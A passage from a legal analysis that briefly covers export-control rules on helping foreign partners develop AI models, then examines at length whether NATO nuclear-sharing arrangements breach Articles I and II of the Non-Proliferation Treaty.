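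Part 810 raises a narrower uncertainty about which assistance counts. Engineers who tuned a model to help operate a foreign nuclear reactor would be assisting the partner with a listed activity, but Part 810 applies only if that assistance is "required" to develop, produce or use the plant or its equipment. Advice on the reactor's controls would probably qualify, while help with a general office assistant at the same plant probably would not.

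Article 8 exempts work that an EU developer's engineers do in a close partner country such as Japan. Elsewhere, they would need authorisation only if the work related to both a forbidden use and a listed item, and a model is probably not a listed item.

BIS could regulate such help more directly, as it already does for work on chipmaking equipment. Section 744.6 requires US persons to get a licence before servicing certain equipment at advanced chip factories in China, even if the equipment is outside the EAR. BIS justified this by saying that the work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. It could issue a similar notice for engineers who help companies from China to train or tune powerful models, without putting model weights back on the control list. The chip rule exempts published information and most individual US persons who work for companies with headquarters in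 the United States or certain friendly countries. If BIS copied the exemption for employees, the new rule might not cover a developer's own engineers.

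## Control over nuclear weapons: the reading that places transfer at authorised use

Like the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans both transferring a weapon and helping others to acquire one. Unlike them, it also bans transferring control over a weapon. Governments disagree about whether this covers the United States' practice of keeping nuclear bombs at air bases in allied countries and training allied pilots to drop them. NATO governments hold that no transfer occurs until an ally receives the power to use a bomb (the authorised-use reading). Many other governments hold that the stationing and training already breach the treaty (the preparation reading).

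### What Articles I and II prohibit

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Article I limits what they may hand over, and Article II limits what every other party may receive. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, sets out the text of both articles, which contain these duties:

| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states (Article I) | Other parties (Article II) |
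|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Not to transfer them to any recipient, directly or indirectly | Not to receive them from anyone, directly or indirectly |
| Control over weapons | Not to transfer it to any recipient, directly or indirectly | Not to receive it from anyone, directly or indirectly |
| Manufacture and acquisition | Not to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire weapons, or to acquire control over them | Not to make or acquire weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them |

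Article I bans transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", including alliances and other nuclear-weapon states, but bans assistance only to non-nuclear-weapon states. The article therefore allows the United States to help the United Kingdom build a warhead but not to give it one.

The recipient's duties do not fully match the supplier's. Article I bans a nuclear-weapon state from helping another state acquire control over a weapon, but the only help Article II bans the recipient from receiving is help with manufacture. When an ally's pilots train with US forces, the ally's role is therefore somewhat easier to justify under Article II than the United States' role is under Article I.

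The words "directly, or indirectly" prevent a supplier from avoiding the ban by using an intermediary. The treaty does not define "transfer" or "control", but it connects weapons and control with "or", so transferring either one breaches the treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, on its cumulative reading, would require both to be transferred together.

### Bombs, locks and allied pilots

The United States began sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies in 1954. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) describes an early arrangement in which allied armies had artillery that could fire nuclear shells while the United States kept the warheads. If the US president decided to use the warheads, he could order their release to the allied forces.

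The US nuclear weapons now in Europe are B61 bombs, which are dropped from aircraft. *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of about 100 bombs at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. US forces keep custody of them in peacetime. Some of the host countries provide "dual-capable" aircraft, which can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs, and their personnel train to handle and use the weapons. Under NATO policy, allied personnel could receive authority to use them during a conflict. All NATO members except France discuss nuclear policy in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group.

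The detailed agreements are secret, so Hayashi (2021), in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited in Light of the NPT*, assumes that they use a "dual-key" system. The United States always holds the first key, so the host cannot use a bomb without US approval. The second key lets the host veto a launch from its territory even if the United States has decided to use the bombs.

The keys are mostly a figure of speech today, but some older systems came close to having real ones. For US missiles based in Britain, the Royal Air Force could turn on the missile and the US Air Force could arm the warhead, according to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*. Modern bombs have Permissive Action Links, coded switches that prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon, so a host country that seized a bomb would possess it but could not readily use it.

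The locks matter much less once the United States has released the code and an allied pilot has taken off, because the pilot presumably needs no further American help to drop the bomb. The legal argument about wartime use is largely about this moment.

### How Washington and Moscow agreed on the text

The main obstacle to the treaty was a US plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. In December 1960 the United States proposed to assign five submarines with nuclear missiles to the alliance, though the president would keep sole control through coded locks. A later version of this "multilateral force" would have had crews from several countries. West Germany was its only strong supporter among the allies. The Soviet Union objected that German servicemen would gain access to nuclear weapons.

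In August 1965, at a disarmament committee of 18 countries in Geneva, the United States proposed that the treaty ban transferring nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. Its draft would also have banned any other action that increased the number of states and organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". Allies could still have shared control with the United States, as long as none of them could fire the weapons alone.

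The Soviet draft, presented a month later, was much stricter. It banned giving non-nuclear states any part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. It also banned transferring the weapons, or control over their placement and use, to those states' military personnel, even those under an alliance's command. On its face, the draft would have barred allied pilots from carrying US bombs in wartime.

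By April 1966 the committee had made so little progress that it left the problem to the two powers. That autumn, three American and three Soviet diplomats worked on alternative wordings. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to name military alliances as forbidden recipients. The Americans would not accept a text that prohibited NATO's existing arrangements. Gromyko then proposed the phrase "any recipient whatsoever", which covered alliances without naming them. The United States gave up the multilateral force and kept its bilateral arrangements with allies.

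The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the Geneva committee on 24 August 1967. The final text has neither the American words "national" and "independent" nor the Soviet ban on involving allied personnel. Selezneva quotes a description of the outcome as "an agreement to disagree" about nuclear sharing, which seems accurate, because each side dropped the wording that would have settled the question.

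### What the United States told its allies and the Senate

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, discussed the treaty in April and May 1967, according to records listed by NATO (2000). Allies wanted to know whether it would end nuclear sharing. The United States replied in a set of questions and answers dated 28 April 1967, which Alberque (2017) reprints. The answers make several points:

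- The treaty deals with what it prohibits, not with what it permits.
- "Nuclear weapons" means bombs and warheads. The United States may therefore supply aircraft and missiles that can deliver them, as long as it does not also transfer the bombs or warheads.
- Allies may consult and plan together on nuclear defence if this does not lead to a transfer of weapons or control.
- Keeping US weapons on allied territory involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". After such a decision, "the treaty would no longer be controlling".

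The United States also gave these answers to the Soviet Union. According to Selezneva, Moscow replied firmly that one-sided interpretations would not bind it, and Washington assured it that they would not. On 10 April 1968 Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach told the US defense secretary that the treaty did not explicitly approve NATO's arrangements because the Soviet Union would not endorse them, but that the Americans had warned of "a very serious problem" if Moscow officially opposed their interpretation.

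The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The US government deliberately waited eight days to publish its interpretation, until the Senate was considering whether to approve the treaty. Hood says 56 states had signed by then. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Nitze told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty would not interfere with existing nuclear arrangements, and that it allowed weapons on allied territory as long as neither the weapons nor control over them passed to non-nuclear states.

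### The authorised-use argument

The American answers, together with NATO's later defence of them, amount to an argument with four premises:

1. A transfer requires that a weapon, or control over it, passes to the recipient. Moving a weapon to the recipient's territory is not enough.
2. In peacetime the United States keeps ownership, custody and control of the bombs, so neither the weapons nor control over them has passed to the host.
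3. The treaty does not prohibit stationing weapons, training allied crews or consulting allies.
4. Control would pass only after a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply.

The first three premises defend what NATO does every day. The fourth is necessary to defend what its pilots are training to do.

### Moving a weapon without transferring it

Dictionaries support both sides on the first premise. To transfer something can mean to move it from one place to another, or to hand over possession or control of it. Flying a bomb from the United States to Belgium is a transfer in the first sense, but not in the second if Americans still guard the bomb and hold its codes.

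Article I bans the transfer of weapons and, separately, the transfer of control over them. The second ban might seem unnecessary if a weapon passes only when control over it passes. Hood answers that the drafters may have wanted to cover cases in which control passes but the weapon stays where it is. An example would be giving an ally the codes and authority to use a bomb already on its soil.

The negotiations give the first premise better support. The Soviet Union's proposals allowed a nuclear power to station weapons abroad if it kept command and control, and the Soviet Union kept a sizeable nuclear force on its allies' territory. Poland wanted to ban physical transfer even if ownership and control did not pass, but the final text contains no such words. India complained that the text did not address stationing weapons abroad or training foreign personnel to use them. India opposed both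 practices, so its complaint is good evidence that at least some critics did not think the treaty banned them.

Other governments understood the text differently. Czechoslovakia welcomed the articles in August 1967 because they left "no loop-holes" for spreading nuclear weapons. Hood concludes from this disagreement that the negotiators never shared one understanding of stationing. That fairly describes the group as a whole, but the wording and the two main drafters' positions still make the narrower meaning of "transfer" more plausible for stationed weapons.

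Colangelo also argues from the treaty's purpose that sharing may mean fewer states acquire nuclear weapons, because an ally that trusts US protection has less reason to build its own. Proliferation among allies was a real concern in the 1960s, when several European governments considered national programmes. However, this argument shows only that sharing can serve the treaty's aim. A state could make the same argument for giving an ally a few bombs outright, which Article I plainly forbids.

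### Custody and the host's veto

The host's veto is the main difficulty for the second premise. "Control" can mean directing something or restraining it, and a host that can stop a launch has restraining control over the bombs. The 1965 American draft would have avoided this problem because it covered only national control, but the final text has no such limit.

The usual defence is that the veto comes from the host's sovereignty over its territory, not from power over the weapons. Colangelo supports the legality of nuclear sharing but calls this argument "rather anemic", because states can give up such sovereign powers by treaty. A better reply is that the veto can only prevent a bomb from being used, and a treaty meant to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons has little reason to forbid that.

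The same distinction matters in Belarus, where Russia began stationing nuclear weapons in 2023. President Vladimir Putin cited US practice as justification. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, has claimed a veto over the weapons, but has also said, "These are our weapons and we will use them." Russia says it keeps full control. The authorised-use reading permits the arrangement if Belarus has only a veto, as Colangelo accepts. If Belarus can decide to use the weapons, Russia has transferred control.

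Consultation in the Nuclear Planning Group is easier to defend than a veto, because arguing for a policy may let an ally influence it but does not let the ally order or prevent a particular use of a bomb. Even so, Hood thinks states outside NATO probably assumed the ban on transferring control would keep non-nuclear states out of nuclear decisions altogether. They had earlier objected strongly to such participation, but did not protest when they saw the final text.

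### What silence about training proves

The third premise relies on the principle that the treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit. *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs* (Bailey, 1968), an Australian diplomatic report from Ottawa, records that Canada's government lawyers relied on the same principle. This is a normal way to read a treaty, but it cannot show that stationing or training falls outside the prohibitions. That depends on what "transfer", "control" and "assist" mean.

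On training, the defenders have a stronger argument, which rests on the words "nuclear weapons". Neither an aircraft nor a pilot's skill is a nuclear weapon. A crew can practise loading and releasing an inert bomb without receiving a nuclear weapon or control over one. The Soviet draft of 1965 shows that the negotiators could have written a rule about military personnel if they had agreed on one.

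Hood notes that the answer could differ if trainees handle real weapons, depending on whether they possess the bombs during the exercise and how much they can do with them. An exercise in which US custodians keep the codes and can stop the trainees at any time would be hard to describe as a transfer of control.

### Whether other states accepted the American interpretation

If all the parties accepted the American answers, the ambiguity of the words would matter much less. The rules of treaty interpretation allow a term to have a "special meaning" if the parties intended one. Colangelo argues that "transfer" and "control" have such a meaning because the Soviet Union knew the American position and did not publicly oppose it while states were negotiating and ratifying the treaty.

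There is good evidence that the Soviets knew of the interpretations. A US briefing paper of 25 March 1967, held by the National Security Archive, states that they understood the interpretations but could not be expected to approve NATO's arrangements publicly. Colangelo quotes a US telegram reporting that the Soviets were not "enthusiastic" about some interpretations but agreed that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit.

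It is less clear whether Moscow agreed to all of them. Both documents are American accounts, and Selezneva, writing from a Russian perspective, reports that Moscow firmly refused to be bound. The sender and recipient of Katzenbach's letter were both American, although Colangelo describes it in a footnote as a message from a Soviet official, which would make it important evidence of Soviet consent. Katzenbach himself wrote that the Soviet Union "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations".

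The treaty also has many other parties, but Hayashi thinks few, if any, of the first signatories were unaware of nuclear sharing. The two powers had argued about it openly, and Washington had shown its answers to important delegations in Geneva. In February 1969, US senators heard that all UN members had received the answers and that none had objected. Hayashi adds that a state that learned of the answers late could have declined to ratify.

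Some states outside NATO saw the American interpretations before signature. In *Cablegram from Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1968), Australian diplomats mention sending them home on 16 March. But a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing the American position, and Hood found no record that the full Geneva committee ever discussed it.

Governments that followed the public dispute knew that US weapons were in Europe and that Washington meant to keep them there. They did not necessarily know that Washington thought the treaty would stop applying after a decision to go to war. Their silence is therefore reasonable evidence that they tolerated stationing, but weak evidence that they accepted this part of the American interpretation.

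### Does the treaty lapse in war?

In 1995 Mexico asked NATO members about the moment when an allied pilot takes off with a US bomb. Mexico understood that control would then pass to the pilot's country. The host states that replied described only the peacetime arrangements.

Hayashi thinks the two countries might share control instead of it passing completely to the ally, but that the United States would certainly no longer have sole control of the weapon. NATO could try to avoid this conclusion by using the British delegate's definition from Geneva, under which proliferation means acquiring an independent capability to fire nuclear weapons, which an ally acting on a US order would not have. But the final text is not limited to independent control. In its answer, the United States also treats a wartime release as a transfer, since it says there is no transfer "unless and until" the decision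 for war. Its position therefore requires the treaty to have stopped applying by the time that decision is made.

Selezneva attributes the wartime argument to General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in 1969, but it had already appeared in the answers of April 1967. Nothing in the treaty's text directly supports the argument. The only reference to war is in the preamble, which treats the spread of nuclear weapons as increasing the danger of nuclear war. Article X allows a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the party must give three months' notice and explain its reasons. If the treaty lapsed automatically when a war began, a party would hardly need this procedure to withdraw because of the war.

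General international law does not help much either. In 2011, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on how armed conflict affects treaties. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. The draft articles are not binding, and the commission wrote them long after 1968. Hayashi notes that lawyers once assumed more readily that war ended treaties, so the American position may have looked more normal at the time than it does now.

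Hood also relies on the treaty's 1985 review conference. In a final declaration adopted by consensus, the parties called strict observance of Articles I and II central to preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". She takes this as an agreement that the articles apply in war. NATO members accepted the wording, which fits her reading, but it describes a shared aim and does not mention war. A NATO government could therefore say that it never meant to abandon its interpretation.

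Defenders have two more substantial replies. One is that disarmament treaties are unusual. Many lawyers still think war can end or suspend them, and a major war is an obvious example of an "extraordinary event" under Article X. Hayashi notes that writers who take this view do not discuss whether a state would still have to give three months' notice. If it would, Article X is of little use in a nuclear crisis that may last days.

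The other reply is based on self-defence. Under Article 14 of the commission's draft, a state defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its right of self-defence. NATO is a defensive alliance, so its members would probably claim this right. They would still have to show that obeying the NPT was incompatible with defending themselves, and the treaty does not stop the United States from dropping its own bombs from its own aircraft. The argument would be stronger if those aircraft had been destroyed and only allied ones remained.

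Even if one of these replies succeeds, the timing and scale of the fighting matter. Mohamed Shaker, a negotiator of the NPT who later wrote a history of it, thought that releasing weapons to allies after a decision to go to war would violate Article I. According to Hayashi, who cites Shaker, the American answer referred to general wars involving nuclear powers and not to local conflicts without them. The answer itself simply mentions a decision "to go to war". The possible cases are:

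| Situation | Under the American answer | If the treaty continues in war |
|---|---|---|
| In a crisis, crews load bombs onto allied aircraft but the United States keeps the codes and custody | No transfer | Probably no transfer |
| The United States gives allies control before any decision to go to war | Breach | Breach |
| The United States gives allies control during local fighting with a non-nuclear state | Breach on the narrower account, but arguably permitted by the wording | Breach |
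| The United States gives allies control during limited conventional fighting with Russia | Unclear | Breach, unless self-defence justifies suspension |
| The United States gives allies control during a general nuclear war | Treaty no longer applies | Breach, unless the parties have withdrawn or validly suspended it |

An early release would therefore be unlawful even on the American interpretation. But commanders may want to disperse armed aircraft before an enemy can destroy them on the ground. They could do so lawfully only if the United States kept real control until the decision for war, for example by withholding the codes.

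A war would also not involve every party to the treaty. The United States owes its Article I duties to all the other parties, including neutral states such as Mexico. It is difficult to see why a decision by NATO governments to fight Russia should automatically end what they promised to everyone else. The narrower claim that a state may suspend its duties in self-defence is easier to justify, but it would require reasons for the particular case, which the American answer does not provide.

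The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. Without it, the United States can still argue that keeping the bombs in Europe is lawful, because it retains custody and control of them in peacetime. But it could not rely on the outbreak of war alone to justify handing them to allied pilots. Training those pilots would also become harder to defend, because Article I forbids helping a non-nuclear state acquire control over nuclear weapons.

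## Preparation as transfer: the contrary reading of the nuclear treaty

Critics of nuclear sharing do not have to wait for a war to make their case. On the preparation reading, the United States already breaches Article I of the NPT in peacetime, because it trains allied pilots and keeps bombs at their bases so that they can use them if war comes. The allies breach Article II by taking part. The argument has four premises:

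1. Article I forbids transferring weapons, or control over them, "directly, or indirectly". The word "indirectly" must add something, and it can cover handing over control in stages.
2. Once an ally has trained crews, adapted aircraft and bombs stored nearby, only a short step remains before it can use one.
3. A plan to give allies control in wartime is hard to square with a promise not to transfer control, and preparing for it helps them to acquire control.
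4. The treaty exists to limit the number of states able to use nuclear weapons, so readers should resolve doubts against arrangements that increase it.

In *Two Legal Issues Confronting NATO and the Non-Proliferation Regime*, Burroughs (1999) relied mainly on the third premise. The United States accepts that control could pass to its allies in a war, so in his view it is already helping them acquire that control. He called nuclear sharing a prima facie violation, meaning one that stands unless the other side can justify it.

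### Whether "indirectly" covers preparation

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because an earlier draft used "indirectly" to cover suppliers that worked through an intermediary. That Soviet draft of September 1965, which Hood quotes, banned transfer "directly or indirectly, through third states or groups of states". The final text omits the phrase about third states, so critics can argue that "indirectly" now has a wider meaning. But it would be odd if that omission had extended the ban to the training of allied personnel, whom the Soviet draft covered in a separate clause.

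*Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, a chapter by Degtyarev and Semenov for the Russian think tank PIR Center, describes Moscow's view that the United States gives its allies indirect control of nuclear weapons in peacetime and direct control in war. In Article I of the treaty, however, "indirectly" describes how a state transfers control, not the kind of control transferred. An ally that helps plan nuclear policy may have indirect influence over the bombs even if no one has transferred control to it.

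### How short the last step is

The second premise is largely right about the mechanics. According to Degtyarev and Semenov, allied exercises include moving B61 bombs from underground storage and mounting them on aircraft, and until at least 1997 the drills used real nuclear weapons. Once the bombs are mounted, the pilot needs only a code of 6 to 12 digits from Washington, which he enters through the aircraft's computer. But the whole process may be much slower than this suggests, since by 2002 NATO measured the readiness of these aircraft in months.

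The larger problem is that the NPT does not generally forbid a state to be close to having a bomb. It protects civilian nuclear programmes, and a country with an advanced one may need much less time than its neighbours to build a weapon. Critics can answer that a civilian programme has another purpose, such as generating electricity, whereas practising how to load nuclear bombs does not. That distinction is fair, but it makes the purpose of the preparation more important than the length of the remaining step.

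### Whether training is assistance

Defenders of sharing reply to the third premise that Article I forbids helping a state to make or acquire weapons, not helping it prepare to use them. But the clause also forbids helping a non-nuclear state to acquire control over weapons. The dispute is therefore about whether training helps an ally to acquire control or only to use a bomb once it has control.

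Degtyarev and Semenov point out that the NPT, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not deal with use. This helps the defenders, because practice helps a pilot drop a bomb more accurately but does not give him control of it. He gets control when the US president releases the bomb. Critics can reply that Article I forbids assistance "in any way", and that no president would release a bomb to an untrained crew.

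But the same is true of an ally without a runway, and if every precondition counted, Article I would cover much ordinary military aid. Under a narrower version of the argument, help is prohibited only if its specific purpose is to let an ally receive control under an existing plan. This would cover nuclear training within NATO but not the sale of fighter aircraft for conventional use. It is the best version of the preparation reading, but it works only if the planned handover would itself be unlawful.

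The fourth premise depends on which states one counts. According to Colangelo, South Africa complained in 1997 that NATO's expansion would increase the number of non-nuclear states taking part in nuclear training and planning. If those states count, sharing spreads nuclear weapons. Defenders of sharing count only the states that can decide to use the weapons, and that number stays the same as long as the United States can refuse.

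### Who has held this reading

States have objected to sharing for decades at the conferences that review the NPT every five years. Hood went through the records:

| Year | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Morocco | Deployment on other states' territory is difficult not to see as contrary to Article I |
| 1985 | Sri Lanka | Stationing weapons under an alliance is a transfer, which both articles forbid |
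| 1985 | Peru | Compliance with Article I is unclear, partly because some states openly intend to hand over control in war |
| 1995 | Tanzania | Stationing would breach Article I if it counts as a transfer |
| 2015 | Iran | Sharing clearly violates both articles |
| 2015 | Russia | NATO's sharing blatantly violates both articles |
| 2022 | Non-Aligned Movement | Sharing clearly violates both articles |
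| 2022 | China | Sharing is itself proliferation and contrary to the treaty's purposes |

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, had already called in 1998 for an end to nuclear sharing. Its 2022 statement carries some weight because the group decides by consensus.

Not all of these states held the preparation reading. Morocco and Sri Lanka objected to the presence of the weapons, which would be a breach even if no ally had trained with them. China described sharing as proliferation but, as Hood notes, did not explicitly say that it violated Articles I and II. Some objections have little to do with transfer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Meeting Works to Keep NPT Goals Alive*, many states at a preparatory meeting criticised sharing because it rests on threats to use nuclear weapons.

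Chinese institutions have continued to press the issue. Pacific Forum (2025) cites a July 2024 report by two Chinese institutes, one for arms control and one for the nuclear industry, and a November 2024 magazine article. According to the article's title, NATO's nuclear sharing challenges the authority of the NPT.

The latest review conference did not resolve the dispute. It ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

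### Russia before and after Belarus

Russia gave the clearest official statement of the preparation reading in 2015, when its delegation said that NATO violated both articles by training servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and letting them take part in planning. The Soviet Union had not openly criticised nuclear sharing after the treaty took effect, and Degtyarev and Semenov date Russia's change of position to 2014.

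Several motives have been suggested for Russia's later view of the treaty. Russia had moved its own short-range nuclear weapons back to storage sites at home, while the United States kept its bombs in Europe and was modernising them. Demanding the withdrawal of those bombs also gave Moscow an answer when Washington proposed talks on Russia's short-range weapons. The United States was also accusing Russia of breaking other agreements. These motives make Russia's later view poor evidence of what the treaty meant in 1968, though they don't make the legal argument wrong.

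Russia then adopted the practice itself. On 25 June 2022 President Putin proposed adapting Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Six weeks later, Russia's delegation told the review conference that NATO's exercises with non-nuclear allies were contrary to Articles I and II. By April 2023 Belarusian crews had reportedly begun training, and in June Putin said the first warheads had arrived.

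Russia's foreign ministry tried to distinguish the two cases by saying that Russia and Belarus belong to a "Union State" with a single territory and a common military doctrine, as Colangelo reports. This argument is weak because Belarus is a separate party to the NPT and Article I forbids transfer to any recipient. By October 2023 Russia was telling other governments at the United Nations that the weapons remained fully under its control, which is essentially NATO's defence.

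### How strong the evidence of acquiescence is

NATO's broadest reply is that the other parties accepted sharing. In international law, a state acquiesces if it stays silent when the situation calls for an objection. States' conduct after a treaty takes effect can also settle the meaning of an unclear term, but only if that conduct is consistent enough to show that the parties agree.

The best evidence about the negotiations comes from the Russian side. Degtyarev and Semenov, who generally defend Moscow's position, write that the Soviet and American foreign ministers agreed that the treaty would not prohibit existing arrangements within alliances, including nuclear planning. They also think the Soviet Union probably knew a good deal about those arrangements, partly because the *New York Times* had described them in 1965.

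But evidence in the same chapter limits what Moscow could have accepted. The chapter cites Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, who recalled that the negotiators never formally clarified what "control" meant. Washington also never asked the Soviets to consent publicly. Adrian Fisher of the US arms control agency told Congress that the Soviets could not be asked to agree to arrangements the United States kept secret.

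The strongest evidence of how the other parties viewed stationing is the final document of the 1975 review conference, which said that all parties had faithfully observed Articles I and II. Hood accepts that this suggests they did not regard stationing as a violation, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both openly doing it. However, Yugoslavia put on record that the document did not faithfully reflect the conference.

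The Soviet half of this evidence is also doubtful. Degtyarev and Semenov say Soviet storage sites in Eastern Europe were a closely guarded secret, passed off as communications facilities. Other states knew about the American bombs, but they cannot have accepted a Soviet practice they did not know about.

Morocco objected to nuclear sharing in 1980 and Sri Lanka did in 1985, but defenders of sharing sometimes overstate how long the silence lasted. In 2023 the United States stressed that Russia had not raised the issue until 2015, and even Burroughs, a critic, wrote that nobody challenged sharing until 1995. The Moroccan and Sri Lankan objections came too late to change the treaty's meaning on their own if the parties had already agreed by 1975 that sharing was lawful. Without such an agreement, it is hard to see how the silence of other states could bind Morocco or Sri Lanka.

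The evidence is also much better for some parts of sharing than for others:

| Practice | Best evidence that states accepted it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stationing | The 1975 final document, and Mauritius's complaint in 1968 that the treaty did not prohibit storing weapons in parties' territories | Objections from 1980 onwards |
| Training | India's complaint in May 1968 that the treaty did not prevent it | India never joined the treaty, and evidence of similar Soviet training is patchy |
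| Joint planning | The understanding between the two foreign ministers | Little sign that states outside the alliances shared it |
| Handing over control in war | Washington made its view public in July 1968 and met no formal protest before the treaty took effect | 56 states had already signed, and the 1985 conference called for observance "under any circumstances" |

Acquiescence is therefore a fairly good defence of stationing but a poor defence of a wartime handover. Training falls in between, because states may have tolerated the exercises without accepting the handover the crews were practising for.

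### What Colangelo and Hood conclude

Colangelo concludes that NATO's arrangements comply with the NPT. He gives most weight to the views of the two principal negotiators and treats Russia's return to its earlier position as further support. By the same reasoning, he considers Russia's deployment in Belarus lawful, as long as Russia keeps ultimate authority over the weapons.

His use of Russia's reversal is open to question. The reversal makes it awkward for Russia to accuse NATO, but it doesn't affect the objections of Iran or the Non-Aligned Movement, most of whose members are also parties to the treaty.

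Hood, whose article appeared in 2025 and again in February 2026, endorses neither reading in full. She concludes that Articles I and II do not settle whether states may station weapons, train allies or plan with them, but do forbid handing over control of the weapons in war. She writes that she had always read the articles as prohibiting sharing and did not expect this result. She concentrates on the words "transfer" and "control" and does not examine whether training violates the separate ban on helping a state acquire control. Her conclusion about wartime would most help the preparation reading under that ban.

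She advises opponents of sharing to rely instead on Article VI, which requires all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. She argues that if NATO members had made steady progress since they joined, they would by now have at least begun to dismantle the sharing arrangements. Russia and Belarus moved in the wrong direction by starting new ones.

NATO could answer that it has made progress toward disarmament. The United States had about 7,300 nuclear warheads in Europe in 1971 and has about 100 bombs there now. Article VI also does not specify which weapons states must give up first. Hood acknowledges in a footnote that states could take other steps for a time, but thinks they would eventually have to give up nuclear sharing as well.

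### Three thought experiments

Real arrangements combine trained crews, stored weapons and plans for war, so it is hard to tell which part matters. A simpler hypothetical case involves a nuclear-armed supplier and a non-nuclear ally, both parties to the NPT, with only one or two of these parts in place.

**A trained crew with no weapon nearby.** The supplier teaches the ally's pilots to drop nuclear bombs but keeps every bomb at home, an ocean away. Under the authorised-use reading, it has transferred nothing. Most people would probably agree, since the pilots have gained only a skill. Belarus was in roughly this position in 2022, when Russia had offered to adapt Belarusian aircraft but announced no plan to send warheads.

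Suppose the supplier has a secret plan to fly the bombs over as soon as war begins. The crew's skill is the same, but the training looks much more like part of a handover. Only the treaty's clause on assistance can reflect this difference, because no weapon or control has passed. Calling the training a transfer would stretch the word and add nothing to the argument.

In NATO's normal peacetime arrangement, the bomb is kept in a vault at the ally's air base, guarded by the supplier's soldiers, and the ally does not have the code to arm it. This is not a transfer under the authorised-use reading, but it is a breach under the preparation reading if the ally's crews are training to use the bomb.

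Suppose the supplier's soldiers go home and the ally's soldiers guard the vault instead. The ally still cannot fire the bomb, so under a strict authorised-use reading there would be no transfer. But Article I forbids transferring weapons as well as control over them, and the ally now possesses a nuclear weapon. This stricter rule is justified because a locked bomb can still be dangerous. As Degtyarev and Semenov observe, a bomb is nuclear because of the material inside it, not because of its code. An ally with enough time might open the bomb and use that material. NATO's legal position depends on US custody as well as on the locks.

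**A code delegated in advance.** The supplier gives the ally's commander the code for the bomb in a sealed envelope, with orders to open it only if war begins. While it is peacetime and the envelope is still sealed, the ally has the ability to use the bomb but not the permission, so the authorised-use reading gives no single answer on whether a transfer has occurred. If only permission counts, a supplier could give codes to all its allies without transferring anything.

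That can't be right, because the supplier would then depend on the commander's obedience. "Control" more naturally means the power to decide what happens to the bomb, and the commander has that power as soon as he receives the envelope. This should therefore count as a transfer under both readings.

The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when the Kennedy administration realised that its custody of bombs mounted on allied aircraft and missiles was largely nominal and that an ally could use one without US approval. The administration suspended further deployments until the weapons had coded locks.

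| Case | Authorised-use reading | Preparation reading | Most natural reading of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained crew, no weapon nearby | No transfer | Breach if there is a plan to supply bombs | No transfer, but possibly assistance |
| Locked bomb, supplier's guards | No transfer | Breach if the ally trains to use it | Probably no transfer |
| Locked bomb, ally's guards | No transfer, on a strict version | Breach | Transfer of a weapon |
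| Code delegated in advance | Transfer if ability counts, not if permission does | Breach | Transfer of control |

The argument that a standing plan is already a transfer also omits a difference between NATO's plan and the sealed envelope. Under the plan, a president can still decide not to send the code, while a supplier that has handed over the envelope no longer has that choice.

### A separate ban on stationing

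The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, bans transfer in almost the same words as the NPT. A separate clause forbids its parties to allow anyone to station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on their territory. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither the United States nor the NATO countries that host its weapons have joined. Degtyarev and Semenov suggest that a host such as Belgium could help break the deadlock over nuclear sharing by joining.

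Defenders of sharing can cite the separate clause as evidence that stationing is not a transfer, since the drafters would otherwise not have needed it. They also have some support from an unlikely source, Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on transfer*, part of a publication that tracks compliance with the new treaty. It defines transfer as passing on possession or ownership, and defines control as the power to use a weapon. Under those definitions, a bomb under American guard in Belgium has not been transferred.

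Critics can reply that drafters also add clauses to settle disputes. Many governments had insisted for decades that sharing breached the NPT, so they had good reason to want an indisputable ban on stationing. The defenders' inference is somewhat more natural, because lawyers usually assume that each clause adds something. But the ban is weak evidence about the NPT either way, because a later agreement can settle a treaty's meaning only if the parties to that treaty made it, and many NPT parties rejected the new treaty.

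The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor argues that a state "indirectly" transfers a nuclear weapon if it delivers the key components in instalments, or supplies technical information detailed enough to build a warhead, knowing that the recipient will build one. It concludes that US exports for Britain's nuclear arsenal breach the NPT. If that is right, the United States cannot defend these exports as mere assistance, which Article I does not forbid between nuclear-weapon states.

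Even this broad interpretation does not clearly cover training crews. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor treats supplying a missile without its warhead as possible assistance rather than transfer, and training supplies no part of a weapon.

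## Applying the tests to a partner's access

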